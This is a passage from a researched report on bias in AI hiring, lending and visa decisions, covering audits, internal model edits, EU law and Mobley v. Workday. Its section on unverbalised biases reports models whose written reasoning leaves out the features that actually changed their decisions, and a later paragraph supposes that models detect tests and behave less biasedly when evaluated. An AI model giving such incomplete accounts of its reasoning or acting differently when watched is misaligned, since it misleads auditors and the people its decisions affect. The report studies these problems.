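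Larger models in the study showed less open prejudice but more prejudice against the dialect. Later tests with other indirect cues also give little reason to expect size alone to solve the problem. In *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), which identifies groups by associated characteristics instead of by name, Llama-3.3-70B had a bias score of 0.39, compared with 0.23 for the much smaller Mistral-7B.

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested whether more recent models had the same prejudice. The 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, answered yes-or-no questions about short texts that differed only in a person's name or in the dialect. All 19 were more likely to call a person hireable with a Black name than with a White one, by 3 percentage points on average. But all were less likely to call someone hireable who introduced themselves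 in African American Language, by 31 points on average. They were also 69 points less likely to call the writer educated.

Törnberg suggests that developers have concentrated on hiring bias related to names because it is the easiest kind to find, and warns that an audit of names alone could make these models look unbiased. Törnberg did not test earlier versions of the models, so the study cannot confirm this explanation. The size of the dialect effect is also uncertain because it was measured on 15 pairs of introductions, which Törnberg created by systematically applying features of the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues found stronger stereotypes in texts with more of these features, so the penalty may be smaller for ordinary writing that contains fewer of them.

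Companies and researchers increasingly use language models to label texts as professional, toxic or intelligent. If a model judges texts more harshly because they are written in a certain dialect, its labels can carry that bias into the data later systems learn from. Törnberg doubts that the usual safeguard, comparing a small sample of labels with human judgments, would reveal the problem.

Ranking people may increase the bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) had three models rate the 2,019 pairs of tweets on traits such as intelligence and politeness. The models generally gave the standard version better ratings, and the difference usually grew when they rated both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was about 50% larger when it rated them together.

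Stating which dialect each tweet used often made the side-by-side ratings more biased. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues, who found more positive stereotypes when a prompt mentioned African Americans. Both results could be right, because a model may have learned to describe African Americans favorably without becoming less biased against the dialect. Kondapally and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings. This training reduced bias for only about half of the traits when the model rated tweets separately, and it was less reliable when the model rated them side by side.

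*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) extends the argument beyond dialect. It proposes that alignment training, which is meant to make models follow human values, teaches them to state the unbiased answer while the old association still drives their decisions. In Yahia and colleagues' experiments with internal states, the associations survived post-training in small models, which supports part of this claim. Whether an association affects a decision may depend on how the model reaches that decision.

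*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) tests models for 15 stereotypes by having them match words, such as terms about careers or families with names like Ben or Julia. A score of 1 means every choice fits the stereotype, and 0 means no overall bias. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.59 when it answered immediately and 0.18 when it reasoned first. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.41 and its reasoning model o3 scored 0.13, although these are different models. Reasoning made no significant difference to Gemini or Llama.

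This is good evidence that some models can avoid acting on a stereotype they still encode. But reasoning did not reduce associations unrelated to social groups, which suggests that it helped when a model recognised a sensitive subject. Reasoning also made almost no difference for words about skin tone, which have ordinary meanings too. It may therefore not help a model that does not recognise a dialect as a sensitive subject.

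### Influences that written reasoning leaves out

A model that reasons before it decides also produces a text that an employer or regulator can read. Turpin and colleagues drew attention in 2023 to the main weakness of relying on this text, which is that it can omit what actually influenced the answer. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, developed an automatic search for such omissions, which they call unverbalised biases. It works in four steps:

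1. A language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests features that might affect a decision, such as the applicant's gender or tone. It does not see any decisions by the model under test.
2. It writes two versions of each application, one with the feature and one without or with its opposite. Another model discards features whose two versions differ in other ways.
3. The model under test decides on both versions. The search counts how often the feature changes a rejection into an approval, and how often it does the reverse.
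4. A further model reads the reasoning behind the changed decisions. If more than 30 per cent of it cites the feature as a reason, the search drops the feature because the model has disclosed it.

The researchers also dropped features that the model often cited in its ordinary reasoning. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 considered two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Without citing religion in either explanation, it rejected one version because of a high debt-to-income ratio and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same ratio.

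A single reversal like this proves little, because a model can give different answers to the same application, so the search is for an imbalance over many cases. For example, a model might approve 226 of 2,500 applications only in the version with a minority religion and 133 only in the version with a majority religion. The difference of 93 applications, or 3.7 per cent of the total, would almost never arise by chance. Claude Sonnet 4 showed an effect of this size, but cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where its decision changed.

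Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on three tasks. The table lists the influences that the models did not disclose.

| Task | Gender | Race or ethnicity | Other influences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Five models favoured women | Five favoured Black applicants | One favoured Spanish speakers |
| Loans | Five favoured women | Two favoured minorities | One favoured minority religions, three favoured good English and two favoured formal writing |
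| University admissions | Three favoured women | Four favoured minorities | None |

The effects of gender and race ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. In the six models other than xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, the search found 22 gender biases, all in favour of women, and 21 racial or ethnic biases, all in favour of minorities. The search often tested the same bias in several ways, for example by changing a first name or a pronoun, so these 43 findings are not independent. But their consistent direction across models from different companies is unlikely to be due to chance.

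So these hidden influences are not the historical bias that critics of opacity usually have in mind. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, but they did not compare the models before and after that training. Bone and colleagues made that comparison on other models and found only limited evidence of overcorrection. The hiring test also used only one job description, for a software engineer, so its results might not hold for other jobs.

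Grok mentioned demographic details more often. One feature related to race appeared in 67.5 per cent of its ordinary answers, compared with 6 per cent of GPT-4.1's. Grok's short list of hidden biases does not mean its decisions were fairer, because the search excludes any influence that a model discloses.

The study also compares QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning with automatic checks, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a related model trained on example answers. On loan applications, the search found the same number of unverbalised biases in both models, although the biases differed. It also dropped almost the same share of features because the models had disclosed them (97.0 and 97.2 per cent). One pair of models is weak evidence, but the comparison gives no sign that reinforcement learning made the reasoning more or less honest.

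Arcuschin and colleagues tested the search by instructing a model to apply biases and conceal them. The search found 34 of 40 concealed biases and correctly flagged none of the 40 that they had told the model to state openly. Real biases may be weaker and harder to find, and the search can test only features that the first language model suggests.

A model told to ignore a person's gender may still be influenced by it. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), five models evaluated CVs for jobs at Japanese companies and favoured women. They still favoured women when the prompt told them to disregard the candidate's name and gender.

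The preference for good English in the loan decisions is closer to the pattern critics fear, because it could disadvantage immigrants whose finances are just as sound. Someone who read the model's reasoning would have missed this preference. They would have noticed it in a follow-up test on hiring, where good English raised an applicant's chance of an interview by 21.5 percentage points and the model cited it in 79 per cent of its reasoning.

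## The case that testing can find bias without an explanation

When a manager turns down a woman for a job, nobody can replay the decision with a man's name on the CV. The manager may lie about the reason or may not know it. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue that software is easier to investigate. They accept that nobody can read an algorithm's code and tell what it will do. But an investigator can run it, change the applicant's sex and run it again. The investigator can also inspect the goal its designers chose and the past cases it learned from.

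None of this testing works on a person. Kleinberg and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study which found that recruiters spent an average of six seconds on each CV. Statistics often can't show whether people's decisions were biased either. A firm that has made ten hires in five years for a job where twenty qualifications might matter will rarely have two candidates similar enough to compare.

Kleinberg and colleagues divide a screening system into two algorithms. The trainer learns from past cases and produces the screener, which scores new applicants. People choose what outcome the trainer predicts, what information it may use and how it learns, including which past cases it learns from. The trainer then produces the screener mechanically, and Kleinberg and colleagues show mathematically that any discrimination in the screener's scores traces back to those human choices. An investigator therefore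 doesn't need to understand how the screener combines its inputs.

Investigators can test for bias in several ways. If a company says it hires for punctuality but has never mentioned punctuality in a performance review, its choice of that outcome looks suspicious. If an outside expert trains a much more accurate model from the same data, the company may have sabotaged its own model or built it carelessly. An investigator can also give the trainer invented records in which Black workers are more productive, and check whether the resulting screener still ranks White applicants higher.

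In reinforcement learning, the reward replaces the predicted outcome. A bank that trains a policy to maximize interest minus losses has written down what it wants from its customers, which a loan officer never has to do.

### What the argument requires

For testing to work, Kleinberg and colleagues say, companies must store the training data and algorithms and let investigators examine and experiment with them. Without such rules, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect. Public agencies are a particular problem because they often buy their systems from vendors, who want to keep the details secret.

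The framework also covers only systems whose data and algorithms stay fixed long enough to inspect. Kleinberg and colleagues exclude services such as web search and online advertising, where new data arrive so fast that companies may not keep enough to reconstruct the system as it was at a given moment. A policy that keeps learning from its own decisions has the same problem unless its owner saves regular copies. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that the law could require such record-keeping. After the 2008 financial crash, American law required firms to keep records of every transaction in the $400 trillion swaps market.

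Records can mislead even when an auditor checks every stored file and finds no error. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a manager who feels threatened by very competent women, so he hires only women who interviewed badly, and nobody records the interviews. The women he hires then do worse at work than men who look the same on paper, and a model trained on employees' performance learns to score women lower.

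### What an outside test can establish

A correspondence test needs no access to the training data. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) describes one of the largest, in which 14 language models each judged 24,024 pairs of applications that differed in whether the name suggested a Black or a White person. The models answered only "yes" or "no" to offering a telephone interview. If a model gave different answers to 5 per cent of the pairs, a gap of 0.3 percentage points between the two groups' rates of "yes" would be enough to rule out chance. A test of this size can therefore show that the name changes some decisions, even if nobody knows how.

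A test can show that a model is biased without showing why. A preference for male engineers could come from web text, from the people who rated the model's answers, or from training that exaggerated a slight leaning, and the test results would be the same in each case. An employer deciding whether to drop the model may not need to know the cause, but a developer trying to repair it does, because a new reward model will not remove a stereotype that the model learned from example answers.

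An outside test can also miss a proxy, a detail that stands in for group membership, if nobody thinks to vary it. For *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) removed names and other personal details from about 10,000 real applications before giving them to language models. GPT-4o still gave a passing score to 77 per cent of Asian candidates and 59 per cent of Native American candidates. Its rates for Black and White candidates were much closer, at 66 and 69 per cent. Swapping names could not have revealed these differences, because the applications had no names in them.

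Such gaps do not prove bias, because the groups may have had different experience or applied for different jobs. Anzenberg and colleagues, who work for the hiring-software company Eightfold, report that its model had smaller racial gaps and better predicted who would get an interview or an offer. That suggests accuracy did not require the larger gaps. But the company was testing its own product against competitors, and if recruiters saw the model's scores when they chose candidates, its accuracy would partly reflect the scores' influence on those choices.

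Automatic searches can find some proxies that people overlook. The search by Arcuschin and colleagues found good English and formal writing, which earlier hand-designed studies had not covered.

### Editing what a model represents

An investigator with access to a model's internals can try to remove its information about race or gender. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did this after finding that ordinary tests gave false reassurance. They asked language models to screen real CVs under different names and told them not to discriminate. In a simple version of the task, the four open models they tested showed racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points.

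The researchers then added realistic details, such as a company's name, location and culture. Adding text from Meta's careers page widened the gap in Mistral Small 24B from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only "yes" or "no". Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the researchers told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates.

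All the gaps favoured Black and female candidates, unlike the usual historical pattern. Removing the diversity language from Meta's text made little difference. The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Claude Sonnet 4 reversed its decision on 63 CVs when the name changed, but none of its explanations gave race or gender as a reason.

To remove the gaps, Karvonen and Marks used the fact that a language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, its internal state, and updates that list layer by layer. They ran invented scenarios about Black and White people and averaged the internal states for each group. The difference between the averages gave a direction, u, along which the state varies with race. They then replaced every internal state v with

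v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

where v · u is the state's position along that direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If the average position is 2 for Black names and 4 for White names, the edit moves every application to 3. They made the same kind of edit for gender, at every layer.

In the four open models, the edit cut the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. On a general knowledge exam, two of the models lost less than half a point, while the Gemma 3 models lost 1.1 and 3.7 points. The edit also reduced a preference for candidates linked to two historically Black institutions, Howard University and Morehouse College, even though Karvonen and Marks built it from scenarios that did not involve colleges. Internal editing can therefore weaken some proxies that nobody has listed. But someone must still choose the attribute to remove, and this experiment covered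 only two racial groups and two genders.

### What remains after an edit

Later experiments suggest that removing the information completely is harder. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) compares ways of switching the gender that Llama-2-7B associates with a person. One common method made the model favour words for the new gender 93 per cent of the time. Yet a new classifier trained on the edited internal states could identify the original gender 99 per cent of the time, up from 78 per cent before the edit. A more thorough method cut this to 63 per cent but also lost some information about the person's profession. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) likewise describes a trade-off between the strength of an edit and accuracy, which developers must measure for each task.

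Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, altered individual neurons instead. In three small models, they reversed the effect of neurons linked to race and ethnicity. This changed some biased predictions, but substantial bias remained. They searched only the last four layers for these neurons, whereas Karvonen and Marks edited every layer, which may partly explain the difference in results.

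A model can also pass an outside test while still representing race internally. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the name. It approved 27.3 per cent of the applications with White names and 27.1 per cent of those with Black names. Inside the model, however, the average difference between the two versions grew through the layers and almost disappeared only in the last one.

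Tripathy and Buckmann then amplified this difference and added it to the model's internal state for 32 approved applications with White names. At the strongest setting, 40 times the original difference, the model rejected nearly all of them when the change was in the middle layers. Shifting the internal state in the opposite direction for rejected applications with Black names had much less effect. They conclude that tests of a model's decisions are not enough.

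The evidence for a hidden danger is weaker than these reversals suggest. The original difference was only about 1 per cent of the size of the internal state, so multiplying it by 40 disturbs the model far more than any name would. Differences between names of the same race had less effect, but they were smaller to begin with, so the same multiplier changed the internal state less. The pattern also varied between models, and in Qwen2.5, approvals of applicants with Black names were the easiest to reverse.

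Tripathy and Buckmann could open a racial gap by changing the instructions without mentioning race, or by retraining a tiny part of the model. They did this deliberately, so the experiment does not show how often it happens by accident, but it does mean a lender should repeat its tests after customising a model. They also tried to split the model's internal state into separate, readable features and found none that corresponded to race, so they could change the signal without being able to explain it.

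Removing information about race or gender can even prevent a model from correcting for bias in its data. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a firm whose managers rate men fairly but give every woman the lowest score. A model given each worker's gender can learn to ignore the women's ratings, but a model without that information will treat them as accurate. They also simulated college admissions with data on American students. When they allowed 14 per cent of those admitted to have low college grades, the share of Black students in the admitted class was 7 per cent if the model had no information on race and 19 per cent if it did.

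### Keeping a record of the reward

An auditor who finds a disparity in a learning system needs to know what changed before the disparity appeared. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposed that designers document what a reinforcement learning system optimises and the risks of that choice. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a template with six sections, covering the system's basic details, purpose, affected people, technical design, evaluation and maintenance.

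In the template, designers describe how they built the reward, where the feedback comes from, whether they filter or reweight it, and how often they retrain the system. They must also list measures that they monitor but leave out of the reward, such as differences in performance between demographic groups, and explain why they left them out. They state whether users can contest a decision and what events would trigger a review, and they record each update and the reason for it in a changelog.

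Suppose that in March a bank doubles the penalty for losses, and in April approvals fall in one neighbourhood. An auditor with a dated record of the change would know where to start. The record would not prove that the new penalty caused the fall, and the bank could leave out something embarrassing. The auditor would also need to run saved copies of the policy from before and after the change on the same applications.

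Companies do not seem to have adopted Reward Reports. The project's website offers a template but names no company that uses it. The closest case is an example report that Gilbert and colleagues prepared on BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot, with help from its designers. The other examples cover a film recommender, a game-playing system and simulated traffic, and Lambert and colleagues present them as illustrations. Hugging Face's *Deep RL Course documentation* covers Reward Reports only as course material.

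### Approving some rejected applicants at random

The most direct way to find out whether rejected applicants would have repaid a loan is to approve a small random share of the people the system would refuse. Altered applications and better records can't provide this information. In the earlier loan audit, the lender refused 400 people from group A and 800 from group B. The table shows what would happen on average if it approved one in ten of them at random.

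| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Random approvals | 40 | 80 |
| Repaid | 16 | 52 |
| Estimated number of refused applicants who would repay | 160 | 520 |
| Estimated share of creditworthy applicants the system refuses | 23% | 74% |
| Approximate 95 per cent range | 16–29% | 71–77% |

Each trial loan stands for ten refused applicants, so the auditor multiplies the repaid loans by ten. After 120 loans, the ranges for the two groups no longer overlap, so the auditor can tell that the system wrongly refuses a larger share of group B.

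With the payoffs in the earlier lending example, where a repaid loan earns €100 and a default costs €900, the trial would lose about €40,000 and leave 52 people with a default on their record. A smaller trial would cost less and might still reveal a gap this wide, but a narrow gap would need more loans. The lender could limit the trial to borderline cases, but it would then learn nothing about people far below the cut-off. It would also learn less from smaller loans, because someone who repays €500 might not be able to repay €5,000.

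The trial would show that the scoring system misses many good borrowers in group B, and the new repayment records could help the lender build a better system. But the trial would not show that the lender should approve everyone it now refuses in B, because only 65 per cent of them would repay and the lender needs 90 per cent to break even.

Random approval would be indefensible in some fields. No court, for example, would release a random sample of defendants it considered dangerous. Kleinberg and colleagues expect researchers to rely partly on natural experiments, which use existing differences, such as those between strict and lenient recruiters that Li, Raymond and Bergman used. But if one automated policy replaces all the recruiters and applies the same rule to everyone, those differences disappear. A policy that explores can provide similar evidence, as long as the company records how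 likely each approval was so that an auditor can weight the results correctly.

### Why testing may still fail

Test results go out of date. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* covers models from GPT-3.5 to 2026 releases and reports that the direction of hiring bias reversed between generations. Only one of the 14 models favoured White names. An employer who relied on an old test might therefore correct for a bias that had disappeared and make the new one worse. In Facchini's repeated audit, by contrast, only the size of the preference changed.

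Frequent testing can deal with much of this problem. A company could alter one detail in each of a sample of the day's applications and run them through the current system again. The extra decisions would cost little and would not affect any applicant. If the policy learns continuously, the company would have to keep the altered copies out of the training data.

A model might also detect that it is being tested and show less bias than it would in normal use. Karvonen and Marks's results fit this possibility, because their models showed less bias in simple, artificial tasks than in realistic ones. But the extra details in the realistic tasks may have affected the decisions directly, and the researchers did not check whether the models had detected the tests. Altered copies of real applications would be harder to identify as tests than a standard set of questions.

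Limited access is the hardest obstacle to overcome, because better test design cannot remove it. Karvonen and Marks could edit only the open models, although the commercial ones also showed bias. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan and Klyman, 2025) found that AI companies disclose least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release. *MÖVE* (2026), a German study of AI for public services, found that only 7 of 39 models had full documentation of how their developers selected the training data. For 15 of the 39, the documentation described no measures against bias.

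An outside researcher can still send thousands of invented applications to a public chatbot, but would need a lender's permission to test that lender's private system.

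## Whether affected people can contest a decision

Until August 2020 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, used software called the streaming tool to screen visa applicants. It rated each applicant red, amber or green for risk, based partly on nationality. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, took the Home Office to court with the help of Foxglove, a legal non-profit.

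Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge*, a statement from the claimants' barristers, describes a feedback loop. Officials were more likely to refuse people whose nationality was on a "suspect" list, and the Home Office then used the high number of refusals to justify keeping that nationality on the list. EIN quotes JCWI's Chai Patel giving the same account and saying that refusals fed back into the risk score.

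Suppose officials would refuse 10 per cent of applicants from each of two countries if they saw no rating. One country is on the list, and its red rating makes officials more suspicious, so they refuse 20 per cent of its applicants. At the next review its refusal rate is twice the other country's, which seems to confirm the rating. In the visa system the record consisted of the officials' own decisions, whereas in the police urn an officer had to find a crime before the record changed. People refused a visa also had no chance to show that they would have kept to its terms.

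The tool had a feedback loop, because refusals helped to keep a nationality on a list. On these accounts, though, it was not reinforcement learning in the strict sense, since no program adjusted its policy to earn a higher reward or approved applicants in order to learn from the result.

The claimants learned how the tool worked only after a long effort to get information, according to the Digital Freedom Fund (2020). The Home Office admitted that it had a list of riskier countries but would not name them, Computer Weekly reported. JCWI could sue without the names because it argued that any use of nationality in the rating was direct race discrimination under the Equality Act 2010. It also argued that the feedback loop made the tool irrational.

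No court ruled on either argument. On 3 August 2020 government lawyers wrote that the Home Office would stop using the tool while it redesigned the process, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) reports. The suspension began four days later, and Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon racist visa algorithm* gives 30 October as the deadline for the redesign. The case shows that a challenge can stop a system, but the description of the loop is still the claimants' account.

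### What a challenger must show

Someone who contests an automated decision generally has to show that a system played a part in it, that the system disadvantaged them or their group, and that the organisation they are challenging is responsible.

Many people cannot get past the first step in contesting a decision. A visa applicant was told about the refusal but not the red rating. On some platforms, people don't even receive a refusal. *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (Wang, 2026) describes freelancers on marketplaces such as Taskrabbit and Upwork who are available for work but gradually stop receiving invitations from clients. Search rankings and ratings influence who gets offers, but a freelancer who isn't invited has little to appeal against.

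To show that decisions disadvantage a group, a person contesting one needs other people's results and a record of who belongs to which group. A single applicant has neither, and the company may never have recorded group membership. Responsibility is hard to assign because a vendor may build the software, an employer may configure it and a recruiter may use it, so each can blame another.

### European rights against automated decisions

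Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person give their view, have a human intervene and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to meaningful information about the logic involved.

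The word "solely" leaves a gap, because a company can say that an employee made the final decision. The EU Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023 in case C-634/21. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her credit score from the German agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Otherwise SCHUFA, which could explain the score, would have no duty to do so, and the lender would owe her an explanation it could not give.

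In February 2025 the court decided, in Case C-203/22, what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to learn which of her data the assessment used and how, in a form she could understand. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not. If the credit agency claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

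This kind of explanation is most useful to someone whose file contains a mistake. If a lender tells a woman that it would have approved her if her income had been €300 higher, she can check whether it recorded her income correctly. But she won't learn whether people from another neighbourhood could be approved with a lower income.

The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, including one that the campaign group EDRi believes would weaken Article 22. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise draft from the member states left that change out. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The existing Article 22 therefore remained the law in December 2026.

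### Which newer European duties apply in December 2026

Article 15(4) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. It requires developers to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to mitigate any loop that remains (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). The high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III include hiring, credit scoring, policing and migration.

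The rule does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the rule's start for Annex III systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

| Rule | What it offers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15(4) | Limits on biased feedback loops | Starts on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Started on 2 August 2026, but its present reach is unclear |
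| AI Act, Article 77 | Documents for public bodies that protect fundamental rights | Applies, but companies do not yet have to produce most of the documents |
| Platform Work Directive | Explanations and human review for people who work through apps | National laws were due by 2 December 2026, and most countries missed the date |

Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start will be exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could launch a hiring system in November 2027 that keeps learning from its own choices. Its learned policy might change a great deal over the next few years without anyone altering the system's design, and the company could argue that Article 15(4) still did not apply. The exemption therefore most benefits systems that keep learning after launch, which are the ones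 Article 15(4) was written for.

Article 86 covers some decisions that Article 22 does not. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the Commission's published text, applies to decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, even if a human makes the final decision. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its start date as 2 August 2026. But the provisions that classify a system as high-risk do not start until December 2027, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on the right before then. AlgoSoc, a research programme, has published an argument that Article 86 will have limited practical effect anyway, because it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

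The July regulation also helps people who look for bias across groups. Equality bodies can ask the authority that supervises AI products for a company's documents, and the authority must request them from the company if necessary. The regulation also lets more organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Without such data, companies and regulators cannot easily compare groups.

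The Platform Work Directive may matter more for reinforcement learning, because ride dispatch is one of the technique's few confirmed uses. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps. The day before the deadline, it listed only three of the 27 member states as having passed the necessary laws: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. People in ordinary jobs have less protection. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) notes that the directive, the AI Act and the GDPR together leave out some of the software that manages conventional employees.

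### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known American case concerns Workday, a company whose software employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, sued it in 2023, saying he had applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through its platform. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the central allegation is that Workday's tools learned from biased data, or copied and worsened employers' past discrimination. No court has decided whether this claim about historical bias is true, and the case does not depend on reinforcement learning.

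Mobley relies mainly on disparate impact, a theory under which a practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended it to. In a race or sex case, the challenger identifies the practice and shows the disparity, and the employer must then show that the practice is job-related and a business necessity. In an age case, the employer can defend a practice that rests on a reasonable factor other than age. In both kinds of case, the challenger does not have to explain how a model reached its scores, so disparate impact is well suited to opaque systems, provided that the challenger can get the figures needed to show the disparity.

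The court's rulings so far have decided which claims may go ahead, not whether Workday discriminated:

- In July 2024 the court refused to dismiss the case. Mobley does not say that Workday was his employer, but that it acted as the employers' agent, as Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains.
- In May 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of California gave preliminary approval to a collective action on age, which let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 or over and invite them to join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard for this approval as a low bar.
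- In June 2026 the judge again refused to dismiss claims against the company, as Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reported. Claims under California law could stay in the case because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

The age claim also faces a legal dispute unrelated to AI. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that job applicants, unlike employees, cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the age discrimination law. *Workday, AI Hiring Plaintiffs Dispute Need For Immediate Appeal* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that in April the two sides were arguing over whether a higher court should immediately review the claim's viability.

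On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to reject wider classes based on race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out the company's arguments and makes clear that they are not findings. These arguments closely match the three things a challenger must show.

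The collective is limited to people whom one of Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened. The company says there is "no evidence" of this for the overwhelming majority. Of the employers that applicants said had rejected them or not replied, 112 had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 had not. If those figures are right, fewer than one in five of these employers used the features, and applicants could not tell which ones.

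On whether the feature disadvantaged older people, Workday says the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages. It also argues that applicants describe the same outcomes whether or not the feature was on.

Workday says it is a software vendor and made none of the decisions. According to Workday, each customer chooses whether to switch the features on and how to configure them, and recruiters decide whom to reject. It adds that two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data.

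The point about identical outcomes is weaker than it sounds because people join a lawsuit like this after being rejected, and employers reject most applicants with or without AI. A useful comparison would cover everyone who applied. Suppose 12 per cent of younger applicants and 10 per cent of older ones reach an interview with the feature off, compared with 12 and 8 per cent with it on. The gap grows from two percentage points to four, which would be evidence against the feature if the employers and jobs were otherwise similar. Workday evidently knows which employers had switched a feature on. Applicants' ages are missing, but an expert might be able to estimate them from graduation years if the records include them.

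The missing data are a more serious problem for the plaintiffs, whoever is to blame. In January 2026 they asked for six more months to prepare their request for class certification, saying that Workday had handed over material late or incompletely. In its order, the US District Court for the Northern District of California said the conduct of the plaintiffs' own lawyers raised "serious questions" about whether they could adequately represent so many people. BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs requested class certification later that year.

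The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, applicants could still sue individually, but each would have to pay for expert evidence about the same software, and few could afford that.

### Federal retreat and local rules

A government agency can investigate without first persuading a judge to certify a class. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces American employment discrimination law, supported Mobley early in the case and cited its own guidance on assessing the impact of AI software. According to Bloomberg Government, the agency later deleted that guidance. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The order could not repeal the statutes, so private lawsuits continue, but it leaves more of the evidence-gathering to people like Mobley.

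Some states and cities have taken the opposite approach. Since October 2026, a Connecticut law, SB 5, has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). The applicant still has to prove the discrimination.

New York City's Local Law 144 deals with evidence more directly by requiring employers that use automated hiring tools to tell candidates and publish the results of a yearly bias audit. The audit divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If a tool passes 20 per cent of men and 12 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age, so it would miss the penalty for older candidates that Bone and colleagues found in most of their models.

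According to Mills, the maximum fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, but the city has struggled to find violations. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller re-examined 32 companies that the city's enforcement department had already checked. The department had found one case of non-compliance, and the auditors found at least 17 possible cases. The auditors also called the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, and three-quarters of the calls never reached the department.

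### Individual explanations or evidence about groups

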